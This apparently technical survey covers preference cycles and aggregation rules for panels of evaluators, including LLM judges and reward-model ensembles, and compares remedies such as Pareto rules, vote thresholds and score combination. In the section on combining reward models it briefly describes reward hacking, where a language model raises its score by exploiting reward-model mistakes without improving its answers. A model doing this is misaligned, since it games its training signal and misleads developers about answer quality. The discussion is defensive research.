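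The result for the 51 subjects shows that weak cycles occur with real measurements, but not how common they are. A subject counts if the search finds even one cycle among the 1,771 triples of the 23 models. Three random rankings of 23 models would produce about 98 majority cycles on average, so the search could find at least one cycle in most subjects even if the metrics conflicted much less than random rankings do.

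Gordienko and colleagues also looked for patterns in the rankings that prevent majority cycles. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. Single-peaked rankings rule out majority cycles, but the any-evaluator rule can still produce cycles. Any two rankings of three models are single-peaked, because at least one model is last in neither, so the rankings in every two-metric panel in the table are single-peaked.

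### A study that found no cycles

In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no majority cycles among four language models. The models read 253 exchanges between Japanese companies and their investors and classified each company's reply on a five-point scale from firm refusal to firm commitment. The researchers used five wordings of the instructions, three temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, and three scoring metrics. They pooled the resulting 45 rankings by majority.

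Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three models, and no three models formed a cycle. But four models form only four triples, and 45 random rankings would produce a majority cycle in only about 9% of triples, so finding no cycle would be the most likely result even if the rankings were random. Chang and colleagues interpret the result as one leading model followed by three that are close together. On exact accuracy in the standard setting, no difference between two models remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

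The any-evaluator rule can be applied using the published win rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won between 67% and 82% of its comparisons with each rival, GPT-5.4 won 64% to 69% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B, and Gemini won 60% against Qwen. No model ranked above another in all 45 settings, so the rule ties all four models when each setting is treated as an evaluator. The result contains no weak cycle, but it doesn't rank the models or even place Claude Sonnet 4.6 first.

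A smaller panel of three metrics produces a transitive ranking. With the standard instructions and the temperature at zero, exact accuracy ranks the models in the order Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen. A second metric, which gives each class equal weight, produces the same order. The third, which measures agreement with the correct labels and allows for chance, puts Qwen ahead of Gemini, 0.340 to 0.339. The any-evaluator rule therefore ranks Claude first and GPT second, with Gemini and Qwen tied for third. There is no cycle because the metrics differ only in the order of the bottom two models.

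### Human panels and the missing measurement

None of these studies used a human panel in which every member ranked every option, and none counted the any-evaluator rule's weak cycles on a panel of separate judges. The frequency of majority cycles does not show how common these weak cycles are, because the two kinds of cycle cannot occur on the same three options when no judge has ties. The frequency of cycles within single judges does not show this either, because a panel of perfectly consistent judges can still produce a weak cycle.

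Brocai and Becker provide the nearest direct measurement, in which one judge's answers in the two orders of presentation act as a panel of two. The highest share of weak cycles they found was 29.3% of triples, not far below the 33% that two random rankings would give. But, as explained earlier, the ties in those cycles seem to come mostly from indecision rather than different standards.

The human data in these studies are suggestive at best. Kohli's measure of effective votes was 5.79 for human annotators and 2.18 for the LLM judges on the first dataset, and was also higher for people on the other two. If people's rankings are similarly independent, unanimous verdicts would disappear sooner as a human panel grows than as a panel of language models does, and the human panel would have more ties. Labels are weak evidence about rankings, though, and the human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas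 are separate comparisons from a crowd, so they don't show how any one person would rank all the options.

Suitable data should not be hard to find. Figure-skating judges used to rank the whole field in each event, which is what the calculation requires. SummEval has ratings from three human annotators for every summary. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* averages these ratings, and averages can't form a cycle, so the calculation would need each annotator's own ratings.

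The answers of the same study's four LLM judges are public and cover 56 triples for each of 30 articles on four criteria, or 6,720 in all. Someone could set aside the triples on which a judge contradicts itself, then apply the any-evaluator rule to the four judges on each of the rest. The share of weak cycles alone would be a poor measure of how similar the judges are, since it would be 23% for four random judges and 19% for four who follow a shared ranking 80% of the time. The share of three-way ties would be a better measure, at 70% for the random judges and 16% for the others.

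## Evidence from reward models

Reward models give each answer a number, so a panel of them can rank answers by a combined score, which can't produce a cycle. The any-evaluator rule instead compares answers pair by pair, and it can produce a cycle with reward models just as it can with other evaluators.

### Two models and four ways to combine them

Suppose two reward models score three answers to the same question.

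| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 5 | 10 | C, A, B |
| Model 2 | 9 | 7 | 3 | A, B, C |
| Mean | 7.5 | 6 | 6.5 | A, C, B |
| Minimum | 6 | 5 | 3 | A, B, C |
| Maximum | 9 | 7 | 10 | C, A, B |

The mean, minimum and maximum all produce different rankings, but none of these rankings contains a cycle, because each rule gives every answer a single number. The same is true of any formula that computes an answer's number from that answer's scores alone.

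The any-evaluator rule ranks A above B, because both models do, and ties C with both A and B. This is the weak cycle from the example of the long and short answers. A system that accepts a new option when any model prefers it to the current one could therefore move from A to C and then to B, even though both models score B below A.

Taking the maximum score across models differs from the any-evaluator rule, although a single model's high score can put an answer first under either. The maximum compares model 1's score for C with model 2's score for A, whereas the any-evaluator rule compares scores only within each model. Under the maximum, C counts as a 10 in every comparison, so B, with 7, can't replace it.

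### Why the scores need a common scale

Adding 10 to all of model 2's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minimum and maximum would swap rankings, with the minimum ranking the answers C, A, B and the maximum ranking them A, B, C. The mean's ranking would stay the same, but multiplying a model's scores can change it. If model 1's original scores were three times as large, the mean would rank C first. The any-evaluator rule gives the same verdicts in all these cases.

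This is a practical problem because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that two equally good reward models can differ by a constant that varies by prompt, which makes the minimum and median across models meaningless. The paper proposes adding a training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) put the scores on a common scale by subtracting a constant from each model's scores and dividing the result by another. They estimate both constants on separate data. They warn that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them.

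### Cycles in the preferences used for training

The human preferences that a reward model learns from can contain a cycle, but the model gives each answer a single score, which rules out a cycle in its own ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive. A model trained on cyclic preferences still scores every answer, and the cycle can't be detected from the scores. For example, Condorcet's panel produces equal scores for all the answers, as does a panel of people with no preference.

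Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the mismatch with a cycle sum. Let *p*(A, B) be the share of comparisons in which annotators choose A over B, and let W(A, B) be its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Then:

cycle sum = W(A, B) + W(B, C) + W(C, A)

This sum is the curl described earlier, with log-odds as the margins, so it is zero for any Bradley–Terry model. On Condorcet's panel, each share is 2/3 and the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no set of scores can match all three shares.

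The name is a little misleading, because the cycle sum can differ from zero without a majority cycle. Suppose the two models in the first table are annotators who choose between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on their own scores. Together they choose A over B 81% of the time, B over C 49% and C over A 49%. The cycle sum is 1.37, but the majority ranking is A, C, B.

The cycle sum can also be zero when the any-evaluator rule has a weak cycle. In an earlier example, all ten evaluators preferred A to B, nine preferred A to C, and nine preferred C to B. If occasional slips lowered the share preferring A to B from 100% to 98.8% and left the other shares at 90%, the cycle sum would be zero, even though the evaluators' underlying rankings would still produce the cycle.

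Dong and colleagues use the cycle sum to bound what they call the agreement cost, the part of the training loss that remains because no single set of scores fits the pooled preferences:

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of (κ × cycle sum²)

The average is over prompts and random triples of answers, and κ is the smallest value of *p*(1 − *p*) among the three pairs. The bound holds for Condorcet's panel but is loose, at about 0.012 compared with a true value of about 0.038. Both figures include draws in which the same answer comes up more than once.

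The bound is less informative about cycles under the any-evaluator rule, which need a unanimous pair. As *p*(A, B) approaches 100%, the cycle sum grows without limit, but κ shrinks fast enough that the bound falls to zero. The theorem also covers only rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the actual shares. That excludes the best Bradley–Terry fit for the panel that judged the long and short answers, because the fit predicts 32% for two evenly split pairs.

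### Do richer representations make the conflict worse?

A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes the score from that list. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into the agreement cost and the information lost when the representation treats different answers as identical.

They illustrate this with Condorcet's panel and two yes-or-no features. If the representation includes only the first feature, two of the three answers have the same representation and must get the same score, although annotators prefer one to the other two times in three. If it includes both features, all three answers have different representations, but the majority preferences among them form a cycle.

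Dong and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human votes on chatbot answers. As the representation grew, the information loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size, which they take as evidence that a richer representation can be worse.

If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a simpler one makes, the model can still use any reward available with the simpler one, so the lowest achievable loss on the same preferences can't rise. A higher total loss must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from restrictions on the rewards, not from the cycle alone. The experiments also don't measure how often the any-evaluator rule would produce cycles, because they pool the annotators' preferences before calculating the loss.

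### When a reward reverses a unanimous preference

A scalar reward avoids cycles, but it doesn't always respect unanimity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model does respect it if training can give every answer any score and has enough comparisons. The model then ranks answers by their average chance of beating a randomly chosen answer, which is equivalent to Borda's method. If everyone prefers A to B, A does at least as well as B against every other answer and beats B directly, so it gets the higher score.

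Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with the same weights for every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues that fitting such a reward can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry training and many similar methods.

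In a small example of this, annotators 1 and 2 score answers by 3*x* − *y* and annotator 3 scores them by 3*y* − *x*, where *x* and *y* are features of the answer.

| Answer | *x* | *y* | Annotators 1 and 2 | Annotator 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 120 | −40 | 0.86 |
| D | 0 | −10 | 10 | −30 | 0.44 |

If each annotator always chooses the answer with the higher personal score, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all six pairs gives weights of about 0.021 for *x* and −0.044 for *y*. The reward then ranks B above A, although all three annotators prefer A.

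Any one annotator's weights would have ranked A above B, so a linear reward that does this exists, but the fitting procedure does not find it. The comparisons with C and D largely determine the fitted weights because they involve feature gaps of 10 to 40 points. A and B differ by only one point on each feature, so their comparison has little influence even though it is unanimous.

In this example, the any-evaluator rule would keep A above B but tie C with both, which produces a weak cycle. The fitted reward has no cycle, but it gets the order of A and B wrong even though the evaluators agree on it.

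### A partial repair for linear rewards

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction, which they call slack, to each answer's linear score. Their method minimises the total slack needed to put every unanimous favourite ahead by a fixed margin. It treats majority preferences the same way, but drops some if they form a cycle. It never needs to drop a unanimous preference, because unanimous preferences among consistent annotators can't form a cycle by themselves.

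With these corrections, the reward always respects unanimity. But new answers have no corrections, so a developer can score them only with the linear part, which may still reverse unanimous preferences. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. Five people ranked four statements on each topic. The researchers sampled 500 topics at a time and represented each statement by 768 numbers.

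| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty for mistakes | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The paper's "16.12%" reduction comes from the last column and is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the total fell by about 92%. The percentages cover the preferences used to fit the rewards, so they don't measure how well the method ranks new statements. Still, they show that reversed unanimous preferences occasionally occur with real data and ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

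Nasipuri and colleagues also show that a linear reward with *d* features can represent any ranking of up to *d* + 1 answers if the features have no special alignment. With 768 features, that is 769 answers, whereas each test had 2,000 statements. The paper cites a 2026 result that the problem persists even for rewards that are polynomials of limited degree.

The same dataset could help fill the gap in the evidence on human panels. It contains 2,710 groups of five people who each ranked the same four statements, which makes 10,840 triples. Random rankings without ties would give about 1,500 weak cycles under the any-evaluator rule. Nasipuri and colleagues count reversed pairs, not weak cycles, but weak cycles could be counted from the individual rankings.

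### How developers combine reward models

Developers usually combine reward models to limit reward hacking, in which a language model learns to raise its score by exploiting a reward model's mistakes, without giving better answers. If one reward model overrates an answer, the others may not. Most methods combine the models' scores into a single number.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these methods are versions of one formula. For models with scores *r*ᵢ, it is:

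combined score = −β log(average of e^(−*r*ᵢ/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. In the two-model example, the ranking changes from A, B, C to A, C, B when β passes about 11, and no value of β produces a cycle.

Another common method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalizes answers the models disagree about. Hahami and colleagues show that this matches the formula exactly if the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution. With only a few models, it can rank answers wrongly. In the two-model example, subtracting the whole variance gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 4, although both models score A higher. The models disagree more about A, and the penalty outweighs its higher mean. The original formula can't produce this error, because its combined score rises whenever any model's score does.

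Hahami and colleagues also note that the approximation can fall below the lowest score any model gives, as it does here for all three answers. So a method that avoids cycles can still contradict a judgment that all the models share.

Simply adding rewards together is still common. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums three basic reward functions and three to ten others found by an automated search. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a cautious approach. It trains several models on preference data, derives a reward estimate from each, and uses the lowest.

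*UMM-RM* (2025) describes two ways to build the combination into one model: averaging the parameters of several reward models, or training a model with specialised parts whose outputs it combines. *BaseReward* (2025) reports a benefit from variety. Adding a reward model trained only on text raised an ensemble's average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7.

### Normalising rewards within a group

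*GDPO* (2026) addresses differences in scale during training. GRPO, a common earlier method, generates a group of answers to one question, sums each answer's rewards, and normalises the totals by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Two answers with totals of 0 and 1 then get the same normalised values as two with totals of 0 and 2, so the larger gap is lost. GDPO preserves the difference by normalising each reward separately before adding them. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses a weighted version of this sum to train a model that searches for information.

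Within one group, the sum can't produce a cycle. But an answer's normalised score depends on which other answers are in its group, so comparisons made in different groups don't have to be consistent with each other. With groups of two, normalisation keeps only which answer each model prefers. In the two-model example, this gives the same results as the any-evaluator rule. A beats B when those two form a group, while C ties with A in one group and with B in another.

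With all three answers in one group, the normalised totals are 0.49 for A, 0.04 for C and −0.54 for B, so the cycle disappears. GDPO uses these values to set how strongly it reinforces each answer, and doesn't replace one answer with another. The example shows only that a sum of scores can produce cycles if the scale changes between comparisons.

### Mistakes that all the models share

Averaging helps only with errors that differ between models. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of 0.5, Afrin and Shihab's formula implies that averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and that adding more models can never reduce it by more than half. The effective number of models follows the same formula that Kohli used for LLM judges.

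Disagreement among reward models doesn't reveal errors they share. If every model gives confident answers two extra points, their scores look the same as they would if confident answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases can't be distinguished from the models' scores without outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. This also limits the any-evaluator rule, because a unanimous preference may be a shared mistake.

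### Systems that keep separate verdicts

A few systems preserve more of the disagreement between evaluators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward models whose weighted votes on each pair should match the split among human annotators. It adds the models one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. Applying the any-evaluator rule to such a group could produce a weak cycle, but the group is meant to represent the split rather than let one vote decide.

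*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses agreement between two reward models to check preference data. People agreed with 86% of the labels this check kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 72% and 61% for a check using a single 27-billion-parameter reward model. Relying on agreement is closer to the unanimity rule than to accepting an answer because one model prefers it.

*RewardAnything* (2025) merges rankings from several LLM judges by finding the longest ordered list that at least K of them agree on. With the rankings C, A, B and A, B, C and K = 2, the list is A, B, which avoids the cycle by leaving out C. Even K = 1 wouldn't give the any-evaluator rule, because the longest list would be one judge's complete ranking, not a mixture of both judges' preferences.

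*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the closest match to accepting answers one at a time. To choose the best of N answers, its procedure puts them in random order, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next answer until none are left. One model judges every pair. If the two models in the first table replaced that model, and the next answer won whenever either preferred it, B would be chosen in one of the six possible orders, even though both models prefer A to B.

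None of these systems uses the any-evaluator rule to accept answers, and no other published example has turned up, although developers don't disclose every detail of their training. The rule's weak cycle has been proven possible for panels of reward models, but it hasn't been observed in one.

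## Ways to avoid the cycle and what each costs

A panel can prevent the cycle by changing how it records disagreements, how it chooses, or how it counts votes. The table applies six remedies to the panel that judged the long and short answers. Evaluator 1 ranks the answers C, A, B, and evaluator 2 ranks them A, B, C.

| Remedy | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave disagreements unranked | A ≻ B, no verdict on C | silence on disputed pairs |
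| Keep every unbeaten option | A and C | no single winner |
| Remember earlier options | A or C, depending on the order of arrival | the outcome depends on history |
| Combine scores | A above B, with C placed by the formula | scores must be comparable |
| Require more votes | same as the first row | minorities lose, and strict cycles can return |
| Delete verdicts until no loop remains | A above B, with C placed arbitrarily | some votes count for nothing |

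### Leave disagreements unranked

Under the Pareto rule, A ≽ B holds only if every evaluator ranks A at least as high as B. Here the only ranking the rule gives is A ≻ B, so no chain leads from B back to A.

Weymark proved in 1984 that leaving two options unranked when evaluators disagree about them is the only rule that always gives a transitive ranking and meets Sen's conditions on individual rankings, pair-by-pair verdicts, strong Pareto and equal treatment. The resulting ranking can be incomplete, whereas Sen's rule ranks every pair but allows ties that are not transitive.

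The panel may not need full transitivity. Suzumura consistency, discussed earlier with the money pump, forbids only loops of weak preferences that contain a strict step. If a panel has A ≻ B and B ≻ C but no verdict on A and C, its ranking is consistent but not transitive. Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that a set of verdicts can be completed into a full transitive ranking, without changing any of them, if and only if it is consistent. The single verdict A ≻ B has five such completions, with C above A, level with A, between A and B, level with B, or below B. The any-evaluator rule's three verdicts have none because they form a cycle.

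Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, worked out which rules are consistent if they satisfy strong Pareto and treat all evaluators alike and all options alike. If there are at least as many options as evaluators, only the Pareto rule qualifies. With more evaluators than options, a rule may also give a strict verdict on a divided vote, as long as

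supporters > (number of options − 1) × opponents

With four evaluators and three options, requiring a vote of at least 3 to 1 is enough to avoid a cycle. Suppose two evaluators rank the options X, Y, Z, one ranks them Z, X, Y, and one ranks them Y, Z, X. Then X beats Y and Y beats Z, each by 3 to 1, while X and Z tie 2 to 2 and stay unranked. The theorem also allows some odd rules, such as one for seven evaluators and three options that strictly ranks two options on a vote of 5 to 2 but not on a vote of 6 to 1.

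The rule gains decisiveness but loses quasi-transitivity, since X doesn't beat Z in the four-person example. The panel's choice can therefore depend on the order in which it compares the options. In *Quasi-transitive and Suzumura consistent relations*, Bossert and Suzumura (2012) prove that, under the standard conditions, only the Pareto rule is both quasi-transitive and consistent.

A panel can still repair a particular group ranking by adding every strict preference implied by a chain of strict preferences. Bossert and colleagues show that this makes a consistent ranking quasi-transitive and keeps it consistent. In the four-person example, the repair adds X ≻ Z. But the evaluators are split 2 to 2 on that pair, and the panel would have left it unranked if Y were not an option. The repaired ranking therefore violates the pair-by-pair condition.

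When evaluators disagree about a pair of options, the Pareto rule leaves the pair unranked, whereas the any-evaluator rule would record a tie. A large panel may therefore end up with hardly any ranking, and the rule doesn't help someone who has to choose between two disputed options.

### Keep every unbeaten option

A panel that only has to choose can discard B, which everyone ranks below A, and keep A and C. The weak cycle doesn't affect this choice.

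The panel can also work through the menu in batches, thanks to the property that Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, called path independence. Writing S(M) for the options the panel keeps from a menu M, the property is

S(M ∪ N) = S(S(M) ∪ S(N))

Quasi-transitivity guarantees that discarding an option early can't save another option that it beats. Suppose the panel discards Y, and Y beats Z. Some option X beat Y, and because strict preferences are transitive, X also beats Z. If the panel later discards X, whatever beat X also beats Z. With finitely many options, this chain ends at a survivor that beats Z.

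This reasoning fails if the panel carries forward only one survivor. Suppose it compares A with C, finds them tied, and keeps only C. B then ties with C, and the panel may pick B. The panel dropped A even though nothing had beaten it, so C was not guaranteed to beat B.

The method can leave a long shortlist. If evaluators rank fifty options at random, about 4.5 options are unbeaten on average with two evaluators, 11 with three and 48 with ten. Real evaluators agree more often than this, but the method is still unlikely to narrow the field much for a large panel with varied tastes.

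The panel could instead keep each evaluator's favourite from the menu, which leaves at most one option per evaluator. The favourites in the example are again A and C. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) gives a theorem that a method of choice is path independent if and only if it collects the favourites of some fixed list of strict rankings. So its result doesn't depend on the order of elimination either, provided no evaluator ranks two options equally.

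Accepting only options that are some evaluator's favourite loses compromises such as M in the earlier example, where X scores 10 and 0, Y scores 0 and 10, and M scores 6 with both evaluators. M is one evaluator's favourite when the menu is X and M, and the other's when it is Y and M, but it is neither's favourite when all three are available. This violates the condition that an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen from the two combined, which *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) calls γ. The method that keeps unbeaten options satisfies γ and would keep M.

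If the panel keeps every unbeaten option, adding a new one can eliminate just one of two options that had looked equally acceptable. Given only B and C, the panel keeps both, but when A is added, B drops out and C stays. Arrow showed in 1959 that this can't happen if the choices follow a complete and transitive ranking. It is harmless if the panel only wants a shortlist, but the panel can't assume that two options on the same shortlist are interchangeable.

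### Remember earlier options

When options arrive over time, the panel may never see a whole menu, but it can still avoid returning to something worse by remembering what it has seen. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay disputing a common argument that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, proposes the rule that a chooser should never settle for an option if she has turned down one she strictly prefers to it.

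For a panel, this means accepting a newcomer if any evaluator prefers it to the current option, unless the panel has already seen an option that every evaluator prefers to the newcomer. In the earlier example of successive swaps, A, B and C have the scores (10, 10), (2, 2) and (11, 1). The panel moves from A to C as before, but then refuses B because both evaluators prefer A. Of the six possible orders of arrival, three end with A and three with C.

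If the evaluators are consistent and rank every pair, the final option is always unbeaten among everything the panel has seen. The panel only has to store the options that are unbeaten so far. It can discard an option that everyone ranks below another, because the better one rules out everything the worse one would. The stored options still make up the long shortlist of the previous remedy, which may not fit in a program's limited archive.

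A short memory only delays the loss. Suppose the panel remembers its current option and the one before it. It can go from (10, 10) to (11, 8), then to (12, 7), and then to (9, 9), which is worse for both evaluators than where it started. By the last step it has forgotten (10, 10), and neither option it remembers is better than (9, 9) for both evaluators.

A single fixed reference point takes less memory than a full list. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) discuss non-deteriorating choice, which requires the chosen option to be at least as good as a reference option. If the reference is the starting option, the panel can never end up with an option everyone considers worse than that one. But it can end up with an option everyone considers worse than one it held along the way. For example, it could move from (10, 10) to (12, 9), then to (5, 12), then to (11, 8). Each new option passes the test against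 (10, 10), but both evaluators prefer (12, 9) to (11, 8).

The drawback of memory is that two panels with the same evaluators and the same current option can respond differently to the same offer. A panel that started with C accepts B, because evaluator 2 prefers B to C, but a panel that gave up A to get C refuses B. Anyone checking the decision would need to know the history as well as the votes.

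A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worries that a related rule makes an agent choose between two plans at the start and then act as though its preferences were complete. The worry partly applies here, because after giving up A, the panel treats C as better than B, though it never reached that verdict. But the panel can still go back from C to A, so the memory rule settles only some of the disputed pairs. The rule also lets the panel alternate between A and C while both remain available, and it doesn't help evaluator 2, whose score falls from 10 to 1 when the panel ends with C.

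John Wentworth suggested the more cautious policy of trading only for a strictly preferred option, and so refusing every tie. A critic argues in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents* that this policy can leave a panel worse off. Suppose a panel holds (9, 9), and (10, 10) becomes available only after it accepts (11, 1). The cautious panel refuses (11, 1) and stays at (9, 9). A panel using the memory rule accepts (11, 1) and then reaches (10, 10), but it risks being left with (11, 1) if the second offer never comes.

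### Combine the evaluators' scores

Ranking the options by their total scores removes the cycle. With the same scores, the totals are 20 for A, 12 for C and 4 for B. In their 2007 characterization, Bossert and Suzumura mention this kind of escape from Arrow's theorem as an alternative to relaxing transitivity.

Any formula that rises when every evaluator's score rises will rank A above B. These formulas can differ only in where they rank C. The sum, minimum and maximum each put it in a different place, as they did with the two reward models. The Pareto rule does not determine where C ranks.

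Comparability is the harder requirement, because rescaling one evaluator's scores can change which option comes first. The panel can check how much the ranking depends on such choices by varying the evaluators' weights. If evaluator 1 has weight *w* and evaluator 2 has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 10, B scores 2 and C scores 1 + 10*w*. So A ranks first for any *w* below 0.9, and C ranks above B for any *w* above 0.1. A panel that can't agree on exact weights may still agree that neither evaluator should get less than a tenth of the total. If the leading option changed at *w* = 0.5, the published ranking would depend heavily on a choice of weights that the panel couldn't justify from the scores.

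### Require more than one vote

A panel could require at least *q* votes for a weak preference. With two evaluators, the only possible quotas are one vote and unanimity, but on a larger panel an intermediate quota can remove a weak cycle caused by a few dissenters. In the earlier panel of ten, eight evaluators ranked the options A, C, B, one ranked them C, A, B, and one A, B, C. With a quota of two, the single votes for C over A and for B over C are no longer enough, and the panel gets the transitive ranking A, C, B.

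When no evaluator ranks two options equally, a quota of two on a panel of ten gives the same strict group preferences as a quota of nine. Under either quota, an option ranks strictly above another only if at least nine evaluators prefer it. The lower quota ties all the other pairs, and the higher one leaves them unranked.

Lowering the number of votes needed for a strict preference eventually brings back strict cycles. The earlier argument about the nine-vote rule extends to other thresholds. Every evaluator objects to at least one step of a strict cycle. If each step has at most ℓ objectors, a cycle through *m* options has at most *m*ℓ objectors in total, so it can't occur on a panel with more than *m*ℓ members. Bossert and Suzumura show that this limit is exact. In the simplest case, ℓ evaluators rank the options in order from 1 to *m*, the next ℓ start from option 2 and put option 1 last,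 and so on for each starting option. Each option then beats the next with only ℓ votes against it.

The table gives the smallest number of votes that rules out strict cycles.

| Options | Panel of 10 | Panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 67 |
| 4 | 8 | 76 |
| 5 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 50 | 10 | 99 |

With three options, the panel needs more than two thirds of the votes to rule out a cycle. Exactly two thirds is not enough, as Condorcet's panel shows. A threshold that prevents cycles among four options may allow one when someone adds a fifth.

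Weak cycles can still occur at these thresholds if the panel treats the remaining pairs as ties. In the four-person example, X beats Y and Y beats Z, so a tie between X and Z would create a weak cycle. To avoid this, the panel has to leave such pairs unranked, so its ranking still has gaps, though fewer than under the Pareto rule.

Vote thresholds don't fully protect a panel that accepts options one at a time. Suppose a panel of ten evaluators requires nine votes for a swap. In each swap, nine evaluators gain one point and a different evaluator loses ten. After ten swaps, each evaluator has gained nine points and lost ten. With a higher threshold, such a decline takes more swaps and is probably less likely, but only unanimity rules it out.

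### Merge the verdicts and delete some

The last remedy starts with every vote and then discards as few as possible. Hu and colleagues merge LLM judges' preferences into one graph and look for the set of arrows with the smallest total strength whose removal leaves no loops. They then rank each option by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows, and break ties alphabetically.

On the two-evaluator panel, the arrow from A to B has two votes, while the evaluators split one to one on B and C and on A and C. The solution that removes the fewest votes drops two single votes, which can be done in three ways, giving the lists A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. The three lists fit the votes equally well, so the position of C depends on details of the algorithm.

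If the evaluators rank every option consistently, the list that satisfies the most votes never reverses a unanimous verdict. Suppose a list placed B above A although everyone preferred A. Swapping the two would satisfy every vote between them. It would also satisfy at least as many votes involving the options in between, because anyone who ranks B above one of those options ranks A above it too. The original list therefore couldn't have satisfied the most votes. This argument applies only to the exact solution, and Hu and colleagues use an approximation because finding the exact one is an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in every case.

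Majority verdicts have no such protection. Suppose three evaluators rank the options A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 3. The smallest change that breaks this cycle is to drop the verdict with the narrowest margin, A over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A. Without C, the panel would rank A above B.

Canidio accepts the same drawback when ordering transactions on a blockchain. The algorithm always returns a complete and transitive order, and it avoids Arrow's theorem by letting the order of two transactions depend on others in the same cycle. The attack described earlier shows that the algorithm may override even a unanimous verdict. But Canidio proves that if an attacker can't create anything that outranks a transaction, it stays ahead of every transaction that all evaluators rank below it, because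 it can't be part of a cycle. Cancellations of old orders are an example when the applications put them first.

Deleting arrows makes most sense when the evaluators are trying to identify one correct order and sometimes make mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove a theorem for this case, assuming that evaluators make mistakes independently and that each reverses each true preference less than half the time. The chance of recovering all the true preferences then approaches 100% as the number of evaluators grows. The guarantee is weak for small panels. With three options in a strict true order and verdicts that are wrong 30% of the time, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance only with about 240 or more evaluators, though the actual chance may be much higher.

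### Choosing once, publishing a ranking or running a process

For a one-off choice, keeping only the unbeaten options is the safest starting point because it requires no common scale and eliminates any option that everyone considers worse than an available alternative. If the panel must name one winner, it can choose among the remaining options by total score, by a vote or even by lot. As long as it eliminates the beaten options before breaking the tie, it can't end up with B.

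A panel that publishes a ranking has to place C somewhere or say that it can't. If the evaluators share a detailed marking scheme, the panel can rank by total score and report the range of weights for which the order holds. If their scores aren't comparable, publishing only the unanimous verdicts is more honest but may give readers very little information. A threshold is a reasonable compromise for a large panel with few options. Deleting arrows suits questions with a right answer, where most disagreements are errors.

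When a panel keeps accepting new options, the simplest protection is to require every swap to raise a fixed score, such as a weighted sum of the evaluators' scores. The panel then needs to remember only its current option and can never move to one that every evaluator ranks below an earlier one. With two evaluators and equal weights, it would refuse to exchange (10, 10) for (11, 1) but would accept (1000, 9), which a panel that requires unanimity would reject. If the evaluators' scores aren't comparable, the panel can store the unbeaten options it has seen and check each new option against them. If it can't store them, it should swap only when every evaluator prefers the new option, though it will then sometimes keep an option that most of its members would replace.
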